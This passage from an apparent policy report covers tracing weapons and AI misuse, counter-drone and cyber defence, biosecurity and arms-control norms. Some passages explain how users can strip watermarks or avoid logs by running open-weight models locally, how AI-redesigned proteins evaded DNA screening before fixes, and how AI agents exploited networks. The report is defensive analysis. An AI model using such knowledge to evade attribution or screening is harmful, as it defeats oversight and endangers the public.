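If the drone crashes or defenders bring it down, its electronics may hold flight logs, photographs or a launch position. Of the 21 states that answered the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's questions, 11 could recover and analyse digital evidence from drones, but only two had presented it in court, and neither reported a successful prosecution. Five states could not collect any physical, biometric or digital evidence from a drone.

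Even an intact serial number may not identify the buyer. Conflict Armament Research documented 28 quadcopters that Iraqi forces recovered from Islamic State between 2016 and 2019, and traced seven to independent distributors. One distributor named an Iraqi IT company as its customer, which the company denied. Another business had sold two of the drones for cash and kept no record of customers or serial numbers. The manufacturer had also listed those two as "digital cameras" on the shipping papers. Requiring shops to record serial numbers would have cost little, but only ten of the 21 states did so.

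### Tracing the parts

When an aircraft can't be traced as a whole, investigators can trace its components. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), published jointly with Conflict Armament Research, explains how the group does this. Field teams photograph the debris and record each marking in a database. They ask the manufacturer who bought the part, then ask that buyer the same question, and continue until somebody refuses to answer or has no records. They then compare hundreds of these chains of sales to see where they overlap.

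By April 2025 the group had documented more than 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons in Ukraine and sent over 1,500 trace requests. Many of the parts had no individual serial number, some were counterfeit, and the teams could examine only the debris they could reach. Even so, the production date of one part showed that the makers of Iran's Shahed drones were still getting new foreign parts quickly. The part was a voltage converter made in China about 14 weeks before the drone containing it was recovered on 22 April 2023.

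One trace began with a North Korean missile fired at Ukraine in March 2024. A European company had legally exported a component to a distributor in Hong Kong, which listed three Chinese wholesalers as the customers. One wholesaler had long-standing ties to North Korea. Another was also a customer for components found in missiles that investigators examined that September. These findings give a government two wholesalers to investigate, but they don't identify the person who diverted the parts.

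### Identifying the model and identifying the user

A closed AI model's logs can link a harmful request to an account, a payment method and an internet address, which gives detectives a lead even if the customer used a false name. An open-weight model on a private machine leaves no such logs.

Watermarks don't fill this gap. One kind secretly favours certain words as the model writes. Suppose the favoured words make up half of ordinary text but 70 per cent of the model's. A 200-word passage by a human would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take seven, so 140 would be very strong evidence that the model wrote it. But the pattern comes from the software that picks the words, which a person running the model at home can replace. Developers can build a mark into the weights instead, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that users can strip or circumvent that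 too.

Even a watermark that survives identifies only the model. Everyone who downloads the same weights gets the same mark, whereas a company that runs a closed model could give each customer a different one. Whoever attacked the South Korean banks reportedly used a DeepSeek model, but so many people can download those models that knowing this did little to narrow the list of suspects.

Misuse is easier to trace when the attacker uses a model hosted by someone else. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software called LameHug, which sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model hosted online. The software had to include access credentials for the host, so investigators had accounts to pursue. If the attackers had run the same model on their own server, investigators wouldn't have had that lead.

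Some evidence doesn't depend on the model, because hackers still rent servers, register web addresses, reuse code and move stolen data. Writing style is becoming a less reliable clue, since a model can produce fluent text in a language its user doesn't speak. Model weights on a seized computer prove little by themselves because many people download them lawfully. Saved prompts, harmful retraining data or a draft that matches the attack would be much stronger evidence, but the user may have deleted them.

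Payments can also identify attackers who have hidden their technical tracks. In 2021 hackers extorted 75 bitcoins from Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The FBI traced the payment through bitcoin's public ledger and seized 63.7 of them. It did not need to know how the hackers had written their software, so the same method would work if an AI model had written it. Tracing payments does not help when an attacker wants destruction or propaganda and never asks for money.

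### Whether the risk of identification deters people

In the simplest model of deterrence, a person misuses a capability only if the expected gain is larger than the expected punishment. The expected punishment is the probability of being identified and punished multiplied by the severity of the sanction.

A hypothetical gun maker could earn $20,000 selling printed guns and regards the likely prison sentence as equivalent to losing $200,000. Police have a 50 per cent chance of recovering one of the guns, a 20 per cent chance of linking it to the maker, and a 50 per cent chance of then convicting the maker. The overall chance of conviction is 5 per cent, so the expected cost is $10,000 and the business looks worthwhile. If better forensic work raises the chance of a link to 60 per cent, the chance of conviction rises to 15 per cent and the expected cost to $30,000.

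The criminologist Daniel Nagin has found in reviews of the research that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence, although in theory tripling either would have the same effect. The chance they perceive also matters more than the real one, so a laboratory method can't deter gun makers who have never heard of it, even if it can help convict them.

Tracing should discourage commercial sellers more than a person preparing a single attack, because the risk of being traced grows with each gun made. If each gun independently has a 2 per cent chance of leading back to its maker, someone who makes 50 faces a 64 per cent risk of being traced at least once.

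Tracing misuse back to a person probably does almost nothing to deter attackers who expect to die. The threat of prison doesn't matter to them, and some want to be known for the attack, so they may even welcome a higher chance of being identified. Their suppliers and helpers usually expect to live, so they are easier to deter.

Investigators can often identify foreign states responsible for misuse, but can't put them in prison. Conflict Armament Research's *Ukraine* records that the organization examined the remains of a missile in Kharkiv in January 2024 and determined that North Korea had made it. North Korea continued to ship munitions to Russia until at least March 2025, according to Hayes. Identifying a government that denies involvement still has some value, because other governments need evidence before they agree on sanctions. But North Korea and Russia were already under heavy sanctions,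 so other governments had little left to threaten them with.

Anonymous groups fear punishment, but they have good reason to think nobody will find them. Investigators may learn a group's habits well enough to connect its attacks without identifying any of its members. Ukraine's computer emergency response team tied LameHug, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. This attribution is useful to defenders, but a hacker who stays in Russia has little to fear from a foreign indictment. Acting on a weak attribution is also dangerous, because attackers can plant false clues and a government might retaliate against the wrong country.

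### Using traces to disrupt suppliers

A trace can reduce harm without deterring anyone or leading to a conviction. If many recovered weapons lead to one supplier, a government can warn, inspect or cut off that supplier. American gun traces allow this because ATF can see when several crime guns came from one dealer or one bulk purchase. Nearly 10 per cent of the guns traced to a buyer in 2023 had been part of a multiple sale.

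The same approach works for drone and missile parts. Hayes reports that hundreds of component supply chains from different manufacturers led to a handful of large distributors. Most of the intermediaries had no direct link to the governments they supplied and only wanted to make a profit. A distributor may well drop a customer who threatens its access to European suppliers, even if it would ignore a moral appeal.

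Traces can also reveal unexpected connections that authorities watching only one country could easily miss. In 2023 investigators recovered a Japanese motor from an Iranian drone near the border between Iraq and Syria. Mizzima's *Suspicious link found between Iranian drone motor and distributor* (2026) reports that the motor's supply chain led through Hong Kong to Synpex Shwe, an arms broker that campaigners had already identified as a supplier to Myanmar's air force.

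Orders that look harmless separately can look suspicious together. A company in western Europe that sold payment systems to restaurants paid €2,400 by bank transfer for a small jet engine and had it sent to the Middle East. It and a second company at the same address also bought other drone parts and ingredients for explosives, using invented employees to deal with the sellers. The goods went to a town near territory that Islamic State held in Syria. An investigator with all the payment and delivery records could see the whole pattern, which no single seller could.

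When one supplier is disrupted, buyers often switch to another. KB Navis, which makes navigation systems for Russian missiles, stopped buying through Europe immediately after the invasion of February 2022, and its trade with a company in China increased. Investigators have to keep tracing new debris to find the replacement supplier. Once users have downloaded an AI model, there is no further delivery to stop. A trace can still lead to a hosted copy, a rented server or someone selling access to an altered model, and the company providing the service can cut off that access before police identify the customer.

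## Building defences against capabilities that have spread

Cutting off a supplier or closing an account works only against attackers who depend on that supplier or account. Defences also work against attackers who don't, without anyone having to identify them. An interceptor stops a drone whoever launched it, and once a company repairs a flaw in its software, nobody can use that flaw, whichever AI model found it.

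### The order of work

Governments often start with a product, such as a jammer, and then look for places to put it. It is better to start with the attack:

1. Name the attack precisely. "Drones" is too broad to plan for, but "a propeller drone flying at night towards an electricity substation" is not.
2. List the steps the attacker has to complete, and find one that the defender can make fail.
3. Compare the cost of making it fail with the attacker's costs and with the damage a successful attack would do.
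4. Deploy the defence, beginning where the damage would be worst.
5. Watch for the attacker's response, and go back to the first step when it comes.

An American government warning from August 2026 shows why the second step is important. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign against Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and other machinery at water and energy companies. The hackers used AI to help write their attack scripts and searched for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. A water company can't stop hackers from using AI, but it can take its controllers off the public internet so that these searches don't find them.

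A defender can prevent an attack from succeeding, absorb it with less damage, or recover from it quickly:

| Attack | Prevent | Absorb | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strike on a substation | Shoot the drone down | Put concrete around the transformers | Keep spare transformers and repair crews |
| Break-in at a hospital's network | Repair known flaws | Separate the systems, so that one stolen password doesn't open them all | Restore records from offline backups |
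| Release of a dangerous virus | Check orders for DNA | Wear respirators and filter indoor air | Treat patients and vaccinate |

Total harm is roughly the number of attacks, times the share that succeed, times the average damage from each success. Raising a defence's interception rate from 80 to 90 per cent therefore halves the harm, because half as many attacks get through. Concrete walls that halve the damage from each successful attack reduce harm by the same amount, and may cost far less than the improvement in interception.

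### Drones and counter-drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence on how long a defence lasts once attackers start trying to defeat it. The war involves two such contests, one over small drones near the front and one over long-range drones aimed at cities and power stations.

Jamming was the first defence near the front, as it was in Myanmar. When pilots changed frequencies, the other side jammed the new ones. In 2024 Russia began using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's video and commands and is unaffected by jamming. Both sides also added software that keeps a drone on its target over the last stretch, after the radio link fails.

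The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but it made a large investment in jamming much less useful. The defenders therefore looked for another step of the attack to disrupt. They hung nets over supply roads and flew small interceptor drones into the attacking drones. Nets can catch a drone however its pilot steers it, but they protect only the places they cover, and weather and shelling damage them. None of these defences has replaced the others, because radio-controlled drones are still common and jamming still works on many of them.

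Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Ukrainian forces neutralised more than 43,000 tactical drones in October 2026, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026).

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shahed-type drones, Iranian-designed propeller aircraft that it now builds itself. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) tracked launches and interceptions week by week in *A war of drones*. Ukraine tested interceptor drones in combat in 2025 and began using them at scale early in 2026. The interceptors flew nearly 55 per cent more sorties in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. Russia launched 2,500 long-range drones in one week that month, and then its launches declined noticeably.

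Harasym and colleagues credit the interceptors for the decline. That is plausible, but Russia may also have been saving its resources for the new jet-powered drones it was preparing. It launched about 350 of them in June and about 1,500 in July. They fly several times faster than propeller drones, so most of the existing interceptors could not catch them. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the jet-powered drones.

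Ukraine then had to combine aircraft, gun turrets and interceptors because no single weapon stops the jets, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour*. By late September it was downing about 55 per cent of them. Fenbert (2026) reports in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* that on 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the figure at 80 per cent or more, and at 95 to 100 per cent for the older drones, but still called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation".

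Russia sent 2,730 jets in September, and about 1,230 of them (45 per cent) got past the defences. That is at least 41 a day, and probably closer to 45, because President Zelensky announced the figures a few days before the month ended. In the week of 22 to 28 November, Russia launched 1,126 jets and Ukraine shot down 871, according to h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The other 255 amount to 36 a day.

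Ukraine's interception rate rose from 55 to 77 per cent in two months, but the number of jets getting through fell by only a fifth or less because Russia launched more. The improvement was still worth having, because at September's rate about 507 jets would have got through that week instead of 255.

*Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) also reports that Ukraine stopped 91 per cent of the other drones and failed to stop roughly 70. That is below Drapatyi's 95 per cent, though he also said that the rate depends on the weather. All these figures come from Ukraine's armed forces, which have an interest in looking effective. Some of the drones that nobody shot down may have crashed or missed their targets, so the number that did damage was probably lower.

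### What it costs to stop a drone

Stopping one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*). The low figure is for an interceptor drone, and the high one is about the price of an advanced Patriot missile.

Because some shots miss, the cost per drone stopped is the price of a shot divided by its chance of hitting. In the example below, the attacking drone's $50,000 price and both hit rates are assumptions.

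| | Cheap interceptor drone | Expensive missile |
|---|---|---|
| Price per shot | $2,000 | $4 million |
| Chance of hitting | 25% | 80% |
| Cost per drone stopped | $8,000 | $5 million |
| Defender's cost for each dollar the attacker spends | $0.16 | $100 |

The attacker runs out of money first if the defender uses the cheap interceptor, but the defender does if it uses the missile. If the attacker then builds a faster drone and the interceptor's chance of hitting falls to 2 per cent, stopping one drone takes 50 interceptors and costs $100,000, and the defender may not have time to launch them all. Vivdych (2026) makes the same point about the real jets in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. Ukraine's missiles can still stop them, but the jets threaten the cheap defences that let Ukraine save those missiles for other targets.

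Comparing the two sides' spending can also mislead. Spending $5 million to shoot down a drone is worthwhile if the drone would have destroyed a $20 million substation or an apartment block full of people. The defender should compare the cost of interception with the damage it prevents, and use the ratio of the two sides' spending to judge how long the defence can continue.

Defenders may run out of missiles before they run out of money. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of the newest Patriot missiles in 2025, and Russia launched nearly twice as many jet drones in that one week of November. F-16 fighters account for 40 per cent of the jet drones Ukraine shoots down, and Drapatyi said Ukraine has trouble getting enough air-to-air missiles for them.

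Russia is paying more too. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) points out that the jets lack the older drones' main advantage, their low cost. Ukraine's interceptors had made the cheap drones much less useful and pushed Russia towards more expensive ones. That is a success for a defence, even though the attacks continued. But Russia seems willing to pay. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, reports that, according to Zelensky, internal Russian documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

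### Why a defended front leaves the rest of a country exposed

A whole country is harder to defend against drones than a front line. Soldiers at the front expect drones, have permission to shoot and can cover the few roads that matter most. Away from the front, there are thousands of substations, airports, bridges, stadiums and markets, and an attacker needs to find only one that is unprotected. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones deep into Russia in trucks and launched them at air bases, including one in Siberia. Russia had some of the world's densest air defences, but they were set up to stop attacks from outside the country.

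The cost comparison also changes away from the front, where the main expense is keeping defences on standby. An interceptor may cost only $2,000, but its crew has to be on duty every night. If a radar, a few interceptors and a crew cost $2 million a year per site, protecting 500 sites would cost a government $1 billion a year. That would be $100,000 per attack if the country suffered 10,000 drone attacks a year, but $100 million per attack if it suffered ten.

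Some defences are also harder to use around civilians. Jamming can disrupt aircraft navigation and emergency radios, and a drone shot down over a stadium can fall on the crowd. Even a false alarm can be disruptive. In December 2018, reports of drones near the runway closed London's Gatwick airport for more than a day. The closure led to about 1,000 cancelled or diverted flights and affected some 140,000 passengers, and the police never found a culprit.

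A country at peace therefore can't copy Ukraine's defences everywhere. It can keep permanent crews at a few places where one hit would be disastrous, and move mobile teams to large public events. Elsewhere it makes more sense to prepare to absorb attacks and recover from them, with physical barriers, spare equipment and practised evacuation plans. These measures cost less to keep in place for years, and they also help after storms, accidents and ordinary bombs.

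Even Ukraine, which has more practice than anyone at defending against drones, can't protect its civilians well. Fenbert cites UN figures showing that 95 per cent more civilians died in October 2026 than in October 2025. Missiles caused some of those deaths, so not all of them were failures of the drone defences.

### AI-assisted hacking in 2026

Defending software has a major advantage over defending a country against drones, because a company that repairs a flaw can protect millions of customers with the same update. The difficulty is getting all of them to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

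Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets an AI model scan a target, try an attack, learn from failure and try again. Companies use the same kind of software to test their own security. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) explains that attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to closed ones. One attacker targeting a healthcare organisation in Argentina named the target and asked for a way in, and the AI agent found and used a well-known kind of flaw in 90 minutes.

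*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) reports that the weaknesses being exploited were not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks also leave many traces, because an agent tries every way in. However, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that later tools may be stealthier.

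This is encouraging, with two reservations. The agency can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, so quiet and sophisticated ones are probably missing from its evidence. And many organisations have known about good practice for decades without following it. A forgotten password or an old server used to be a small risk because no human attacker would bother to look for it, but it becomes dangerous when looking takes almost no effort.

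On 5 December the FBI issued a similar warning, describing campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI named no victims, but the American cybersecurity agency CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks.

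One of the tools, ARTEX, shows why defenders can't rely on removing attack software from the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that ARTEX came out in July as an open-source testing tool and disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A count through late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, and 90 per cent of them first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and security teams, so this isn't a count of attackers.

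The FBI wants organisations to automate their first response to cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, describes the FBI's advice to let software cancel stolen passwords and isolate infected systems immediately, and to have staff review those decisions afterwards. Otherwise, an attacker that works in minutes will finish before anyone has read the alert.

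David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is more cautious about automated defence in a post quoted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds and loses little when it fails. A defending agent works on live systems, where a mistaken firewall rule can shut down the business it is supposed to protect. Company directors may see little difference between such a shutdown and a successful attack, except that they can complain to the people responsible for the shutdown.

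The two positions are compatible. Chismon proposes judging each automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Cancelling one employee's password does well on these criteria, because the employee can get a new one in ten minutes, while disconnecting a hospital's medication system does badly. An organisation can automate password cancellations today and keep a person in charge of disconnecting critical systems like the hospital's.

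Help with recovery can run short in a large wave of attacks, because the victims all need it at once. Some security companies are already turning away would-be clients for lack of staff (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*), although others in the industry say they are coping. An organisation that plans to call for outside help should sign the contract in advance and practise restoring its backups without help.

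### Earlier access for defenders and the wait for fixes

Since defenders can fix a flaw permanently, it seems sensible to give them the best models first. Anthropic has done this since April, when it gave trusted defenders Claude Mythos Preview, and extended the approach in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

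The approach has a good record so far at finding flaws. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, and in late September Martin reported that no comparable rise in attacks had followed. The rise came that autumn, when attackers used cheap open models to exploit old weaknesses. Many organisations still hadn't fixed these, although defenders had used the adaptation buffer to find new flaws.

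More fixes can make things worse for a slow organisation. Suppose a hospital group can test and install 150 fixes a month, and its suppliers send 200. After a year, the group is 600 fixes behind. If better AI models double the number of fixes to 400 a month, the group ends the year 3,000 behind. Attackers can study each published fix to locate the flaw, and AI has made it much faster to work backwards from the fix to an attack.

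An organisation is exposed for the time it takes to install a fix, minus the time attackers take to exploit the flaw. If the organisation needs 45 days and attackers need 30, it is exposed for 15 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 44 days, even though the organisation is no slower. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites a Verizon report in which 31 per cent of data breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. One would expect this rise if attackers were getting faster and defenders weren't.

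Installing every update at once is also risky. CyberScoop mentions recent American outages that seem to have come partly from mass patching of flaws found by AI. A large company can try an update on a few machines for a day before installing it everywhere, but a small clinic with one part-time technician often has to choose between installing an untested update and leaving a known flaw unpatched.

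The gap will probably become more serious in 2027. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute has built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the institute hadn't planted a flaw in the exercise for the models to find. The NCSC now advises organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, attackers could have the same ability between April and July.

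The NCSC earlier forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. This may have been technically right, since people still choose the targets and the attacks seen so far are mostly simple. But the forecast left organisations with very little warning, and defenders shouldn't plan around the most likely date when preparation takes years.

Early access should therefore go to people who can get fixes installed as well as to people who can find flaws. That includes the volunteers who maintain widely used free software and the companies that run computers for hundreds of small clinics or towns. Wider access is riskier, because any approved user might misuse the model or lose control of an account, but the developer can still withdraw access. Public money to replace old systems and pay technicians would probably help small organisations more than access to a better model.

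### Defences against a biological attack

Because biological defences are the slowest to build, most of the work has to happen before there is any attack to respond to:

| Defence | What it does | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on DNA orders | Keep some people from obtaining dangerous material | The software exists, but covering every supplier takes new laws |
| Disease surveillance | Gives earlier warning of an outbreak | Months or years to set up, then days or weeks to detect a new disease |
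| Respirators and air filtration | Reduce infection by most airborne diseases | Immediate if already in place, many months if factories have to expand |
| Vaccines | Prevent illness from one disease or a few related ones | About 11 months for Covid-19, plus the time to make and deliver doses |

Companies that screen DNA orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. If they find a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the material.

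Screening software needs constant updating. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues showed that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. The researchers warned the software's makers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs judged most likely to work. The team tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. Their method is a good model for the field because defenders found and repaired the weakness before anyone was known to have used it.

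If prevention fails, early warning is the next best defence. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers. If cases double every three days, an outbreak detected a week earlier is about five times smaller (2 to the power of 7/3), and one detected two weeks earlier is about 25 times smaller. Health workers can trace the contacts of 40 patients much more easily than those of 1,000. But early warning helps only if somebody acts on a signal that may turn out to be a false alarm.

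Respirators can protect people before anyone has identified the disease. A well-fitted N95 mask filters at least 95 per cent of fine particles, whatever virus is in them. If each patient would otherwise infect three people, the outbreak will shrink only if masks, filtered air and distancing together prevent more than two thirds of infections. That is hard across a whole population, but may be possible for the nurses, power workers and delivery drivers everyone else depends on.

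Protective equipment has to be stockpiled before a pandemic begins. In March 2020 American officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. Reusable respirators cost more each than disposable masks but last for years, so a stockpile of them needs less space and less frequent replacement.

Vaccines are the last defence to arrive. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and volunteers received the first trial doses of Moderna's vaccine in March. Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December. Design took only days, and most of those 11 months went into testing and manufacturing.

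The 100 Days Mission, an international effort, aims to cut the time needed to develop a vaccine to 100 days by preparing prototype vaccines, trial sites and factories in advance. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024), Barnsley and colleagues estimated that reaching this target in 2020 would have prevented more than eight million deaths. Their estimate assumes that factories and health services could have kept up with the faster schedule. It is also based on a natural virus from a family researchers had studied for years, whereas an attacker could choose a less familiar pathogen.

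### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe ask how this balance changes when both sides invest more. That question is more useful than the common approach of treating the balance as a fixed property of a technology, as if drones simply favoured attackers.

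Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that, in both land invasions and software, growing investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. When two small armies face each other across a long border, the attacker can walk through gaps in the defender's line. Enlarging both armies a little gives the attacker more soldiers to send through. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, the gaps close and further growth favours the defence.

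A simplified example shows how it works for software. A program has ten serious flaws. The attacker and the defender search equally hard, and each independently has a probability p of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it found the flaw and the defender didn't, which has a probability of p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

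1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

The attacker usually finds nothing when both sides barely search for flaws. If both search moderately, they tend to find different flaws, so the attacker nearly always has one that the defender missed. If both search almost perfectly, hardly any flaws are left for the attacker.

The last column below accounts for delays in installing fixes by assuming an 80 per cent chance that the attacker's target has installed each available fix. The chance per flaw then becomes p(1 − 0.8p).

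| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker has a way in, if everyone installs fixes at once | Attacker has a way in, if the target has installed 80% of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

Better AI models move both attackers and defenders down the table. An organisation that installs fixes at once goes through a temporary worst period, then eventually becomes about as safe as it was before anyone searched for flaws. The slower organisation hardly reaches the safe period. The modelled results support giving defenders strong tools, but they also show that those tools achieve little while fixes remain uninstalled.

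The theory depends on several things staying the same. Both sides have to invest at comparable rates, and a town council doesn't match the efforts of every criminal who might scan its network. Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws, although AI can check that code before release. Attackers may also change weapons. In the spring of 2026, Ukraine was getting close to the favourable end of the curve against propeller drones, but then Russia switched to jet-powered ones, which moved Ukraine back towards the middle.

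### Attacks with no affordable defence

Some attacks may never reach the point where more spending favours the defender. Ukraine stopped only 8 per cent of Russia's ballistic missiles between September and late November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). It shot down 26, which implies that Russia fired about 325. The missiles arrive at several times the speed of sound, and few weapons can hit them. Effective interceptors exist, but their price and limited supply leave people unprotected.

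The objection is more serious for capabilities that anyone can get than for ballistic missiles, which come from states that other governments can identify and threaten. If an engineered disease spread before anyone noticed, and killed many people before a vaccine was ready, a good defence might have to work nearly everywhere from the first day. Because an attacker could choose any one disease, defenders would have to prepare for all of them. The case for permanently keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists relies on attacks of this sort.

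This asymmetry shrinks if the defender chooses measures that don't depend on the particular disease. Clean indoor air and a store of respirators protect against most airborne infections, natural or deliberate, and they reduce ordinary flu in the meantime. A government can therefore justify some of the expense even if no attack ever comes. A vaccine for a single rare virus is harder to justify this way.

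Such broad measures would make an attack less deadly, but nobody has shown that a whole country could afford enough of them to contain a disease designed to spread. Until somebody does, a developer whose model could help an amateur make such a disease shouldn't assume that the rest of society will be able to contain the harm.

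## Norms and agreements against harmful use

Some attacks have no affordable defence, so much depends on whether the people capable of them choose to carry them out. A norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave, and it can restrain someone who already has the weapon, the file or the model. Governments write some norms into treaties, while others are unwritten professional habits.

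### How a norm restrains people

A norm discourages people from using a capability that remains available to them. When people regard an act as shameful, a government that commits it may lose allies, and a company may lose customers and staff. Governments also find it easier to agree on sanctions against someone who broke a rule they all accepted. Norms also affect what professionals will help with. An attacker who needs a chemist has far fewer to choose from if most would refuse and some would call the police.

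These pressures work differently on different people:

| Who should comply | What they risk by breaking the norm | Where the pressure fails |
|---|---|---|
| States | Allies, trade and votes in international bodies | A powerful friend protects them |
| Firms and developers | Customers, staff and investors | A rival gains by ignoring the norm |
| Armed groups | Local support and hopes of recognition | The group wants to be feared |

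The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 1998 that a norm spreads slowly until about a third of states accept it, and that others then join quickly to avoid standing out. The ban on landmines was one of their examples. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and 122 signed the Mine Ban Treaty that December, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

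Whether governments deny violating a norm or do it openly is a useful sign of the norm's strength. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that Thailand accused Cambodia, a member of the mine ban treaty, of laying mines along their border in 2025, and that Cambodia denied it. A government that denies an act expects others to condemn it, while one that announces the act openly expects few consequences.

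### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

Chlorine can kill people, but waterworks worldwide need it, so a treaty can't simply ban it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, deals with this through its general-purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose.

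Inspectors can measure how much of a chemical a site holds, even though they can't see what its owners intend to do with it. A waterworks that treats 100 million litres a day with 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre uses 300 kilograms a day, or about nine tonnes a month. If inspectors found 200 tonnes there, nearly two years' supply, the manager would have to explain why.

The convention also lists particular chemicals, but the lists mainly determine what members must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. The ban on chemical weapons applies even to chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Export-control lists cover only what they specify, which is why small drones fall outside them. Members must also make the ban part of their criminal law, so it applies to individuals and companies.

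By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, under international inspection. This is an impressive result, but most of the stockpiles consisted of purpose-made weapons in state arsenals, which inspectors could find and count.

Syria was a much harder test of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces then dropped chlorine on opposition areas for years and used sarin again in 2017. Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute counted 336 chemical attacks during the war up to early 2019 and attributed about 98 per cent to the government and the rest to Islamic State.

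The punishment was slow and weak. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint inquiry that had been naming the culprits. In 2018 members of the convention gave its own inspectors the job of naming them, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States, Britain and France also bombed Syrian chemical sites in 2018. President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

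Syria always denied the chemical attacks, and no member has left the Chemical Weapons Convention. The norm therefore survived, but it did little to protect Syrians, because their government was fighting to stay in power and, with Russia's protection, could withstand the consequences of breaking it. Giving up the declared stockpile still made some difference, since chlorine is far less deadly than sarin.

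A similar rule for AI would make it a crime to hold or retrain any model for the purpose of building a biological weapon. It would not need a list of dangerous models and would not restrict ordinary users. But the quantity test would not work, because a terrorist and a biology student each need just one copy of the weights. Prosecutors would have to prove intent from prompts, retraining data or purchases, as they do under Canada's law on gun files.

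UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires every state to have laws against non-state actors acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against anyone assisting them. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) recommends that governments affirm that the resolution covers the risk from AI. This would take little effort, since the resolution is binding and needs no new treaty.

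### The Mine Ban Treaty

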